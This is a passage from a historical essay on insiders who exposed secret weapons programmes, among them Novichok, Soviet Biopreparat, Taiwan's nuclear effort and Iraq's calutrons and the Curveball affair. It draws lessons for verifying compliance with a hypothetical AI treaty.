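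Mirzayanov made his disclosure the same month that negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Russia was about to sign. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. Mirzayanov was warning the other negotiating states that Russia would join the ban with chemical weapons they didn't know about. But the Convention did not come into force until 1997, so he, like Vanunu, had not reported a treaty violation.

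Security officers arrested him in October and accused him of disclosing state secrets. To show this, the investigators had to collect expert statements confirming that the new agents existed, as the military's expert had done for Kreiser's aircraft. His trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994. He refused to take part because it was secret, and spent several more weeks in jail for refusing.

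Prosecutors dropped the case against Mirzayanov that March, on the ground that he had committed no crime. The accusation had always been weak, because he had published no formulas and the lists of secrets he was accused of violating were themselves secret. Russia's constitution of December 1993 barred the authorities from applying unpublished rules that affected people's rights. Scientists and officials in the West had also been campaigning for him, at a time when Russia's government cared what they thought. I doubt the legal argument would have been enough without that pressure. Mirzayanov emigrated to the United States in the mid-1990s.

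### What the disclosures achieved and cost

| Who | Was a treaty in force? | Who received the information? | Did the programme stop? | What did the discloser pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullerjahn | Yes | Allied inspectors, according to the charge he was later cleared of | No | Six years in prison |
| Ossietzky and Kreiser | Yes | The public | No | 227 days in prison for Ossietzky, exile for Kreiser |
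| Vanunu | Not for Israel | A British newspaper | No sign that it did | 18 years in prison, then restrictions |
| Mirzayanov | Not yet | Russian and American newspapers | Apparently not completely | His career, weeks in jail and a secret trial |

None of these disclosures clearly ended a programme. German rearmament kept growing, and Hitler announced it in 1935. Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, and experts still believe it has them. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

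Tscheu finds that by the mid-1920s the Allied governments already knew about most of Germany's violations and to some extent tolerated them. The German foreign ministry worried that French and Belgian voters would read about the violations and make their governments act. Telling a treaty's members that one of them is cheating doesn't make them want to do anything about it. In some situations the public may be a better audience than an inspectorate, because a government finds it harder to ignore its own voters than a confidential file.

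The German penalties also suggest that reporting to inspectors was more dangerous than publishing. Journalists convicted of treason got 18 months on average, usually in a fortress, and could go on writing from their cells. Bullerjahn got 15 years of hard imprisonment, the maximum under section 92, for allegedly informing the treaty's inspectors. His is a single case, and the court believed he had taken money, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide. But it is consistent with the statutes of most countries, which still reserve the heaviest penalties for secret dealings with foreigners. If a treaty relies on confidential reports, people will have to report by the route that has been punished most heavily.

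The German trial records show clearly how judges reasoned, but they are poor evidence of how often people spoke up. Ebermayer recalled a year with about 600 treason cases pending but only four convictions, because his office had to open a case for every complaint. Over the life of the republic, the Reichsgericht convicted journalists of treason in only 11 cases. Those 11 are not typical, because the foreign ministry got prosecutors to drop the cases it thought would do most harm abroad. The disclosures that most alarmed the government may therefore never have reached a judge.

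The people who said nothing don't appear in these trials. The two units Kreiser described had 60 to 80 aircraft between them and needed pilots, mechanics and clerks. Many of these people must have known they were working for a forbidden air force, but no court had reason to ask them why they kept quiet.

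## Defectors who revealed Soviet germ weapons and Taiwan's bomb programme

The Soviet Union hid a forbidden weapons programme for longer than Weimar Germany did, and employed far more people on it. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons, and became one of three governments, with the United States and Britain, that keep the treaty's official text. In 1974 it founded Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian biotechnology organisation, where scientists secretly worked on turning diseases like plague and smallpox into weapons. The first senior insider known to have told another country about Biopreparat did so in October 1989, about fifteen years after it was founded.

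Such an insider could not report to an inspectorate, because the Convention never set one up. A member state that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Anyone who wanted a powerful government to act had to approach its diplomats or spies, and so became a defector or a recruited source whatever his motives.

### How Biopreparat stayed hidden

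Christopher Davis, a British defence intelligence officer who later inspected some of the laboratories, described the network in the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*. It had about 50 establishments, some of which did legitimate work while others researched or produced microbes. Biopreparat also had factories that made its own equipment and biochemicals, so fewer outside suppliers could notice anything odd. Its money came from the military budget, and the Ministry of Defence ran a separate set of germ-weapons laboratories with its own staff.

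Estimates of Biopreparat's size vary widely. Davis spoke of tens of thousands of people over 25 years, and some estimates put the network at 30,000 to 40,000. The Irish Times' obituary of its first senior defector, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, gives several thousand scientists and technicians. These figures may be compatible, since the larger ones probably include guards, clerks and factory workers. The number who understood that they were breaking a treaty must have been smaller, but nobody seems to know by how much. Davis thought that some of the scientists he met in 1991 had probably never heard of the Convention. If so, they could not have reported a violation of it.

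The civilian cover also gave the Soviet Union an excuse to refuse inspectors. Davis said staff could claim that a laboratory was doing commercial work and that its details were trade secrets. The engineer's government could make a similar claim about a data centre that serves hospitals.

The West's best early clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. A military germ-weapons facility stood just upwind of the district where people fell ill, as Hoffman recounts in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was a good cover story because people do catch anthrax from infected animals. Many Western academics doubted that the outbreak proved anything, and Davis recalled that intelligence staffs drew a lot of criticism. Even proof of a leak would have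 exposed only one military compound, not the supposedly civilian network growing elsewhere.

By the late 1980s, Davis and his colleagues were convinced that the Soviet Union had a large secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones", as he put it, but few details about the weapons.

### Vladimir Pasechnik tells the British

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and had a practically unlimited budget for Western equipment and good staff. His team produced a form of plague that could survive in the air, which low-flying robot aircraft were meant to spray over an enemy. He grew unhappy with the work in the mid-1980s and began planning to leave in 1988, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In October 1989 they sent him to France on business, and he defected to Britain.

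His account changed how British analysts saw the programme. They had been debating whether its weapons were tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, capable of deciding a whole war. Davis said his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik, because it indicated a large strategic element. Soviet scientists were working on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person, so an attacker could infect some of a country's people and let them infect the rest. The scientists were also trying to make microbes that resisted antibiotics.

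British officials had several ways to test what Pasechnik told them:

- Davis and specialists from other fields questioned him over several months, and they already knew enough about the programme to compare his answers with earlier intelligence.
- In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Soviet sites.
- In 1992 Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account, according to Saxon's *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001).

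Britain and America confronted Moscow before the second and third checks came, relying on one defector's word and whatever they already knew. In wartime an inspectorate would probably have to decide on similar evidence, and might wait years for a second defector.

### Private protests and Soviet denials

Pasechnik's disappearance also alerted the Soviet government. Internal papers that Hoffman published show that within weeks officials were preparing for awkward questions. In December 1989 they decided to stick to the tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a timid proposal to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He denied that there had been an accident at the compound and pointed out that an exchange would contradict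 the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Two Communist Party officials then complained that the deputy minister responsible had "no right to disclose" such information, although he had only sent a draft to 15 colleagues.

Many proposals for reporting violations rest on the hope that outside knowledge of the violation will strengthen whoever inside the government wants to comply. Pasechnik's defection did give more open-minded officials in Moscow a reason to raise the subject, but they lost the argument to the people who ran the programme, who had more power.

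The American and British ambassadors privately delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990, more than six months after Pasechnik defected. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a letter about the programme the next day, at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman calls Zaikov's account very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners. It is unclear how much Gorbachev had known until then. A protest based on an insider's report can therefore help even the accused government's own leader, who may otherwise have only sources that his generals control.

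The denials continued at every level. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and handed him a short paper on it. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it was true but would check. President Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. In late July a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer, and on 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to an unpleasant story that might have made Baker doubt his honesty.

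### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, the Soviet Union let a small British and American team spend two weeks visiting four supposedly civilian sites, one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one in Siberia. The hosts had had more than a year to prepare since Pasechnik defected. Davis told PBS Frontline that they allowed no video cameras, insisted on taking any photographs themselves and used up the visitors' time with speeches.

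At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the team found a large six-sided steel chamber. The hosts claimed that the lights inside did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a small torch, one of the hosts grabbed it and held on for several minutes, apparently taking it for a secret sampling device. Dents covered the inside of the steel door, which suggested that scientists had set off explosions in the chamber to test how germs would spread. The hosts said the dents came from workmen hammering the door because it fitted badly.

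At Koltsovo, in Siberia, Davis asked whether the scientists had any smallpox. They said no, then kept his group in a room for about an hour while they made phone calls. He saw test chambers that he thought suited weapons work, in buildings where he believed the scientists had produced and tested smallpox. He did not find a weapon or catch anyone making one.

Pasechnik's information still helped the inspectors a great deal on these visits. Because he had described the programme, they knew which buildings mattered and could recognise what they were looking at. But the Soviet Union would not accept their expert judgement and a few dents as proof. The inspectors came home more suspicious than before, and Soviet officials went on denying everything.

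Davis also noticed that some of the scientists seemed afraid he would take back information that implicated them personally under international law. Fear of foreign punishment gave them a reason to help their government lie, so an inspectorate should settle the question of immunity, which Article X leaves open, before it interviews anyone.

### Ken Alibek and Yeltsin's admission

In December 1991 a Soviet team that included officials from Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defence paid a return visit to the United States. The Americans showed them laboratories converted to other uses and a rusting old weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and described their former programme in great detail. Davis thought this convinced some of the visitors but not all, and that hardliners persuaded Moscow to keep something in reserve in case the Americans started again.

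One of the visitors was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director. He has said he believed the Americans were secretly making germ weapons too until the tour changed his mind. He left for the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. If his account is right, a treaty may get insiders to report violations by letting them see that the other side is complying. A scientist who thinks his country is merely keeping up with a cheating rival has much less reason to report his own country. That belief is easy to maintain in wartime, when nobody can visit the rival.

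In early 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, told British leaders in London that he had discovered the germ-weapons programme was still running. He promised to close it and said he wanted its chiefs sacked, according to Davis. Pasechnik had defected more than two years earlier. Russia also admitted the Soviet violation that year in a declaration under the Convention. Meeting notes from 1992 in the Meselson Archive (2025) record a speaker saying that the political leadership had at last prevailed over narrower interests.

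The change of government evidently mattered a great deal. Yeltsin could admit the programme because he could blame it on the people he had replaced, whereas Gorbachev would have been confessing to something done under his own leadership. Britain and America knew what to ask Yeltsin because of Pasechnik's report, but the report might have had no result for many more years if the Soviet Union had survived.

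### The laboratories that remained closed

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement on how to resolve the remaining doubts. Russia said that it had ended offensive research and closed a testing site, and that it would halve the staff of its military biology programme (Los Angeles Times, 1992). It also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, provided they respected commercial secrets, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. These terms were far better than those Davis's team had in 1991.

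The statement left military sites for working groups to discuss. British ministers later told Parliament that British and American experts had visited five non-military sites by April 1994, according to its official record, Hansard (1994). They also said that officials from the three governments had met in London that April and in Moscow in September, and had discussed a document on the rules for visiting military facilities. In April 1999 another minister told Parliament that those were still the only two meetings, according to Hansard (1999). Davis said in his interview that, as far as he knew, no outsider had seen the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories.

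Kazakhstan, by contrast, inherited a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk that had been ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order. It did not inherit the army that wanted to keep the factory, and after independence its government let American experts in and accepted their help in dismantling it.

Davis believed that Russia kept some offensive capability. He argued that once scientists have worked out how to make a germ weapon, a state can stop production, keep the knowledge and start again when it chooses. A state could presumably do the same with a forbidden method of training AI. Inspectors might get the chips switched off while leaving a team that knows how to repeat the training run.

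### Why London and Washington kept quiet

When Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, about five weeks after Pasechnik defected, he did not mention biological weapons. According to Hoffman, other matters were pressing, including Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power. The American and British governments hoped that private pressure would let the Soviet leaders close the programme without public humiliation. They were similarly careful with Yeltsin. Davis recalled that nobody wanted to destabilise a new president who might depend heavily on the army, and that the West told Russia it would not condemn it publicly if it dealt with the problem.

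There was a good case for this caution. A public scandal might have helped men like Yazov, who had blocked even the Foreign Ministry's timid proposal and who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. It might also have wrecked the arms treaties then under negotiation, by persuading Western legislators that Moscow would cheat on those too.

The government published its conclusion but withheld the evidence. The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson quotes a report to Congress on 6 February 1991, a month after the first visits, in which President Bush stated that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme since the 1930s and was still violating the Convention. Sceptics who had heard such accusations since Sverdlovsk had no new way to judge whether this one was true.

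Secrecy also protected Pasechnik, whose name did not appear in the British press until January 1993, according to The Spectator (1993). But it prevented the treaty's other members from assessing his account, and it meant Soviet officials never had to answer him in public. Even in the joint process of 1992, the parties exchanged information only in confidence, as a British defence minister explained in Hansard (1994) when he refused to describe what Russia had revealed.

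All this might discourage an insider who is deciding whether to report. A foreign government might believe her fully and still take no action, as the Allies sometimes did with German rearmament, and it might not tell her what it had decided. Seeing no inspection or news coverage, she might reasonably conclude that her report never arrived and try again by a more dangerous route. A treaty could at least require the inspectorate to acknowledge a report and to tell all members, within a fixed time, whether it considers the accusation credible.

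### Doubts about some of Alibek's claims

Alibek's confirmation of Pasechnik's account was important because he had held a senior post in the same organisation and defected separately. Some of his later claims were harder to accept, such as his account of a "chimera" virus that combined smallpox with other viruses. Russian officials called this nonsense and asked why anyone would bother when smallpox is already terrifying enough. When PBS Frontline asked Davis about it, he said that any weapons programme has weapons in use, others under development and people thinking about the future. He placed the chimera "right at the edge" and took it seriously because such research would make sense, not because he had seen evidence of it.

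An administrator as senior as Alibek would know from direct experience that Biopreparat existed, what it produced and who ran it. He would often know about experiments at a particular laboratory from other people's reports, and scientists who want more money may exaggerate their progress to their superiors. He could have honestly repeated an exaggerated report. Alibek also became a public expert on germ weapons and published a memoir in 1999, and audiences want something new from a man who has already told his main story. That pressure is a reason to treat his claims with caution, but it isn't evidence that he made anything up.

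It would have been a serious mistake to reject his whole account because of the chimera, or to accept the chimera because the rest had proved true. An inspectorate should record separately what an insider saw, what he heard from colleagues and what he worked out for himself. With a covert AI programme, the engineer can vouch for 10,000 busy chips. Her opinion of what the finished model will be able to do is worth much less. (Some Iraqi defectors' stories were to prove far less reliable than Alibek's.)

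### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's reactor

Taiwan began secret work towards a nuclear weapon in 1966, two years after China tested its first. The army sent young officers to study in America, officially for peaceful purposes. One of them, Chang Hsien-yi, said they all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. In 1969 or 1970, a stranger who claimed to be in the nuclear power business rang Chang and offered him lunch, but he declined because he had an assignment to complete. Years later he realised the caller had been from the CIA.

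Chang earned a doctorate in 1976 and went home the following year to work on computer simulations of nuclear explosions. By 1980 he had changed his mind about the project. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had warned that his country would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and Chang believed him. When CIA officers approached Chang again on a trip to the United States that year, he agreed to talk. They gave him a lie-detector test to check that he wasn't a double agent. He did occasional tasks for them and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer in a safe house in Taipei, answered questions and handed over photographs of secret documents.

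Chang was deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a recruited source until January 1988, when he defected and the CIA took him, his wife and their three children to America. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) explains that American officials thought his information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could trace it to him. They could not safely confront Taiwan with it while he was still there.

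The CIA got Chang and his family out before using his evidence, which is one way to protect a source who could be identified from it. The engineer faces the same risk, since an inspection based on her report would narrow the suspects to a dozen people. Chang also kept supplying documents from his desk until the United States was ready to act, so Taiwan did not get the year's warning that Pasechnik's departure had given Moscow. But to do this he spent years committing what his government regarded as a serious crime. An inspectorate that wanted the same advantage would have to run informants inside member states, as an intelligence service does, and few governments would sign a treaty that allowed it.

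Taiwan's programme then ended quickly. President Chiang Ching-kuo died that January, and American officials pressed his successor to cooperate. By 24 March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs and had shut down its largest civilian research reactor, according to a news brief in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Workers later used 50 trucks and most of the island's daily production of concrete to fill the plant. Taiwan also gave up its heavy water, which such reactors need. By the end of the year the United States had no significant concerns left.

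### Why Taiwan stopped and the Soviet Union did not

| | Biopreparat | Taiwan's bomb programme |
|---|---|---|
| Secret work began | 1974, building on older work | 1966 |
| First senior insider known by name to have informed | 1989 | Early 1980s |
| Evidence in foreign hands | Pasechnik's testimony and patchy earlier intelligence | Chang's testimony, photographed documents and earlier inspections |
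| Means of pressure | Worse relations with a nuclear superpower | Reactor fuel, arms and protection from China |
| After the insider left | An admission in just over two years, under a new government; military laboratories still closed in the late 1990s | Construction stopped within about ten weeks; main work over within a year |

The obvious difference is American power over Taiwan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, notes that defying the United States would have cut Taiwan off from its closest ally, from fuel for its power stations and from imports its defence industry needed. Nobody could threaten the Soviet Union in that way, or could easily do so now to the United States or China, the two countries whose compliance would matter most to an AI treaty.

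The United States also had power over Taiwan in the 1970s, so power alone doesn't explain the result. The CIA judged in 1974 that Taiwan had a weapon clearly in mind and could make one in about five years, as the Taipei Times (1999) reported. Under pressure, Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised in September 1976 not to separate plutonium, and in 1977 Taiwan accepted a secret agreement restricting its research. In 1978, after American inspectors found signs of work on uranium enrichment, Chiang declared that Taiwan had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons (quoted in Burr, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, 2007), but the work resumed.

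Chang added evidence that Taiwan could not explain away. Albright told Cheung that Taiwan's cover stories had been "unbelievably good" and that American officials hadn't known how to break through them. A promise not to develop weapons is hard to enforce when the other side can always describe its work as civilian. With Chang's documents, American officials could name a particular building and demand that Taiwan fill it with concrete.

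His departure was only one cause of the shutdown. Albright and Stricker date the American decision to act to 1987, when the Reagan administration feared that Taiwan's president would soon die and that a powerful general, Hau Pei-tsun, might seize control and order nuclear weapons built. In 1985 Hau had told the nuclear institute to get within three to six months of being able to produce them, because the army did not think it could hold out longer than that against a Chinese attack. The United States therefore had a reason to act quickly as well as evidence. The new president in Taipei was also willing to cooperate, which is something the two cases have in common.

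Chang had another advantage over the engineer because he informed a friendly country. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence, and American officials had strong reasons to limit the embarrassment. Even so, he could not be certain where his information would go. Albright and Stricker found that the United States and China shared limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities, although it is unclear whether any of it came from Chang.

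Taiwan issued a warrant for Chang's arrest, which expired in 2000, but he never went back. In Cheung's article Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies in Taiwan, calls him a traitor for giving away something Taiwan could have used to bargain with Beijing. Su Tzu-yun, of a Taiwanese defence institute, thinks the island has lost little because precision missiles can do a similar job. Chang insists that he did it for the people of Taiwan. Albright and Stricker want the government to recognise him as a hero, but they write from the United States, which got the outcome it wanted. Chang decided for 20 million people that they were safer without the bomb, and they have had to live with China's threats ever since.

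### Fifteen years and a foreign trip

These men stayed silent for years partly because they had not yet turned against the work. Chang turned down a lunch invitation in about 1970 because he was excited about the project, and he took another ten years to decide it was dangerous. Pasechnik worked for years before his doubts became serious. Alibek apparently believed in the American threat until late 1991. All three had built careers on the secret work, and they changed their minds after seeing enough of it or of the other side. An inspectorate that approached such people only once would miss most of them.

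Each man's decision also depended on going abroad. The CIA made both its approaches to Chang in the United States. Alibek saw Pine Bluff months before he defected. Pasechnik had wanted to leave since 1988 but had no chance until his superiors sent him to buy Western equipment that his laboratory needed. They might not have sent him if the programme had been self-sufficient or the country had been at war. Treaty drafters can learn from these cases, but so can a government hiding an AI programme, which would be wise to buy its chips through people who do not know what they are for.

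A treaty could try to recreate the foreign trip by requiring senior researchers from every declared laboratory to attend technical meetings in neutral countries several times a year, with time alone and an inspectorate office nearby. The state would send its most trusted people, have some of them watch the others, and keep their families at home. But Pasechnik and Alibek were also among the Soviet Union's most trusted people. Baker and colleagues' secured offices might work even better, since nobody would have to go abroad.

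A delay of fifteen years would make insiders useless against a covert AI programme that needed only a year or two. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since Soviet scientists had no safe way to report the programme, and many joined after it had become normal. People who watch a government sign a famous treaty and break it a few months later might react faster. Still, neither case suggests that somebody will speak within the 29 days that the engineer's training run takes.

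Both cases are known because someone eventually talked. If a state ran a forbidden programme, dismantled it and kept everyone quiet, the programme would be missing from the historical record, and the average delay before disclosure would look shorter than it really is. For the same reason, an estimate of how often insiders speak is likely to be too high if it starts from Biopreparat. The records can also leave out people who spoke. Albright and Stricker found that Chang, contrary to what many had assumed, was not spying for the United States in the 1970s, and concluded that at least one other person, who has never been publicly named, probably was.

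## Iraq: true and false reports from defectors

Chang and Pasechnik reported real programmes, but an inspectorate will also hear from people who are mistaken or lying. Iraqi defectors made both true and false reports within ten years. In 1991 an engineer revealed a nuclear programme that foreign intelligence services had largely missed. In 2000 an asylum seeker in Germany began describing germ-weapon laboratories that did not exist, and his story became part of the case for a war.

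Inspectors had unusual powers in Iraq. The ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq, which had been defeated, to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

### The engineer who revealed the calutrons

In May 1991 an Iraqi drove to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991). The newspaper called him a senior nuclear scientist. A 1991 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a young electrical engineer who had trained abroad and gone home in 1990 to get his family out, only for the government to put him to work on its secret nuclear programme.

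He said that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons. A calutron fires a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms slightly more than that of the heavier ones. A collector can then catch the lighter atoms, which are the ones a bomb needs. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then given them up as slow and expensive. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that American analysts had therefore assumed Iraq wouldn't use them.

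The first inspections had seemed to go well. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), Iraqi staff helped inspectors find and measure nuclear material that Iraq had already declared, and showed them where the staff had buried reactor fuel during the bombing. But a government can help inspectors with what it has declared and still hide what it has not.

The engineer's account gave inspectors something specific to look for. At Tarmiya, which he had described as a large production site, workers had torn out the electrical equipment and bulldozed rubble around. But they could not easily disguise a building with a power supply of more than 100 megawatts, or the cranes, cooling systems and chemical plant that calutrons need. Calutrons leave behind uranium with unusually few of the lighter atoms, so inspectors collected soil samples to look for it.

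On 28 June, inspectors arrived unannounced at a site in Fallujah. Guards kept them out, so they climbed a water tower and filmed 60 to 80 trucks leaving. They chased the convoy in a jeep and filmed calutron parts on the trucks until Iraqis fired warning shots. On 7 July, about two months after the engineer reached the checkpoint, Iraq admitted to three secret enrichment programmes, though it claimed they were civilian.

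He may have been badly wrong about how much highly enriched uranium Iraq had made. News reports claimed he had said 40 kilograms, but the inspectors' best estimate was 3 kilograms at most. An American official told the Bulletin that he had no first-hand knowledge of the amount, and compared him to a car worker who fits one part and then claims to know the car's top speed. As with Alibek, the right response was to check his claims separately.

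A later defector's tip led inspectors to the building and room in Baghdad where Iraq kept its nuclear documents. *Iraq's Bomb* (Albright and Hibbs, 1992) reports that they found the archive on 22 September, less than a week after Iraq's ambassador told an IAEA conference that there was no weapons programme. Iraqi forces then trapped the team in a car park with the papers. Once the inspectors had found the documents, the case no longer depended on the defector's word or on anyone knowing his name.

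The original engineer was less protected against publicity. American radio reported his defection within weeks, and an official told the Los Angeles Times that Iraq might now put its remaining scientists under close watch. Publicity about one insider can prevent others from defecting, even if it doesn't harm the first.

### Hussein Kamel in Amman

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's forbidden weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM had already forced Iraq to admit part of its germ-weapons programme. Early that year the inspectors had confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its civilian laboratories could use. In July Iraq admitted making germ-weapon agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

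Kamel's departure forced the government to guess what he would say. On 20 August officials led UNSCOM to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family, where inspectors found more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents about all types of forbidden weapons, according to a 1995 IAEA report. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding them. Whether or not that was true, the government gave up the papers before inspectors had interviewed him. An insider who escapes can therefore be useful before saying anything, because the government no longer knows which of its lies will be exposed.

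Inspectors questioned Hussein Kamel for three hours in Amman on 22 August 1995. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995) records him saying, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. But he also said Iraq had kept missile blueprints and production moulds, computer disks about its nuclear work and two hidden missile launchers. He considered the launchers a first step towards resuming production.

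The interview also has weaknesses as evidence. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM, asked whether Iraq had made missile warheads for germ weapons. When Kamel said it had made very few, Ekéus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Iraq had declared the same number, but Kamel's agreement adds little because Ekéus had supplied it. Kamel also denied that Iraq had begun a crash programme in August 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel. Iraq had already admitted to the programme when he was interviewed, and the IAEA's report treats it as real.

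Kamel was not obviously trustworthy either. He told the inspectors he had taken no part in the government's wrongdoing, but Time's *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime* held him responsible for brutal repression after the Gulf War and treated his denial that he had met the CIA as a lie. An inspectorate that listened only to people uninvolved in wrongdoing would not have heard his account.

Kamel's most important claim turned out to be largely right. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and probably its germ weapons in 1991 and 1992. But Iraq did this secretly and kept too little proof. Nikita Smidovich, one of the inspectors in Amman, told Kamel that they could find no trace of the destruction. A state that secretly destroys forbidden weapons, or secretly deletes a forbidden AI model, may struggle to prove later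 that it did so.

Kamel returned to Iraq in 1996, and gunmen killed him shortly afterwards. In October 2002 President Bush named him in a televised speech making the case against Iraq, as Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed* recounts. Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone became widely known only when Newsweek obtained the interview record and reported it in its issue of 3 March 2003, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*. The invasion began less than three weeks later. His account could not prove what Iraq had done since 1995, but anyone who cited him as a witness to the weapons should also have mentioned that he said Iraq had destroyed them.

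### How Curveball's story reached the United Nations

Intelligence officers gave the codename Curveball to an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. From January 2000 to September 2001, an American military intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports, in which he claimed that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. A presidential commission, the WMD Commission, later investigated how so many people came to believe him, and its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) describes each mistake in unusual detail.

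The first problem was that German intelligence questioned the defector itself and wouldn't let the Americans do so, claiming that he would refuse to talk to them and spoke no English. An American who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a bad hangover. The meeting was meant to test his claim that he had been near a germ-weapons accident, but the results were inconclusive.

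Nobody took responsibility for checking who he was. The American service that distributed his reports saw its job as passing them on and left analysts to judge whether they were credible. The analysts could tell that his descriptions were detailed and technically sensible. American contractors tested his design for a mobile laboratory and found that it worked, but this did not prove that Iraq had built one.

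Three other people seemed to confirm Curveball's story, each in a single report. American military intelligence declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but didn't withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his claim in October 2003. Intelligence also confirmed that some of the places Curveball described existed, but a CIA officer objected that this showed only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work.

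Contrary evidence made little difference. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that aerial or satellite images showed a wall across the route Curveball said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. They had underestimated Iraq before 1991, when it hid the calutrons, and were determined not to be fooled again. The engineer's true report therefore helped make them more willing to believe Curveball's false one.

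In October 2002 the main American intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It cited several sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories, without making clear that nearly all the information came from one man, Curveball, whom the CIA had never questioned. Around the same time, a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making up his claims and that questioning him would be a waste of time. German officials later told the Los Angeles Times that they had made clear they could not verify what he said. But their intelligence service had officially continued to support him, and the official at the lunch had warned that the service would deny these doubts if anyone asked.

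That December, a senior officer from the same CIA division argued against relying on Curveball. A weapons analyst argued for relying on him and won, partly because a manager thought she knew the case best. The division chief later said he had warned both the CIA's deputy director and its director before Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the UN in February 2003. Both men denied it. The commission was confident that the deputy director had heard some version of the doubts, but found no evidence that anyone had passed them to Powell. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reported that Powell relied mainly on Curveball's word when he showed the UN drawings of the laboratories and described an accident that he said had killed 12 people.

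After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began, and had been outside Iraq when the supposed accident happened. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports two months later.

The CIA concluded that he had probably lied to get permanent asylum. He had become less helpful after Germany gave him the right to stay. Asylum is one of the main things a treaty can offer a frightened insider, but offering it based on how valuable the information sounds rewards exaggeration. Article X avoids some of this problem by basing protection on whether a report is honest rather than how important it is.

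### Why a false report can look better than a true one

The commission found no evidence that anyone had directed Curveball. A hostile government could prepare a false source much more professionally, supplying genuine photographs, the names of real colleagues and a correct floor plan, then adding one false claim about what happens in the basement. The engineer at the wartime data centre might have only her memory, because copying files could get her caught, so the false report might come with better evidence than her true one.

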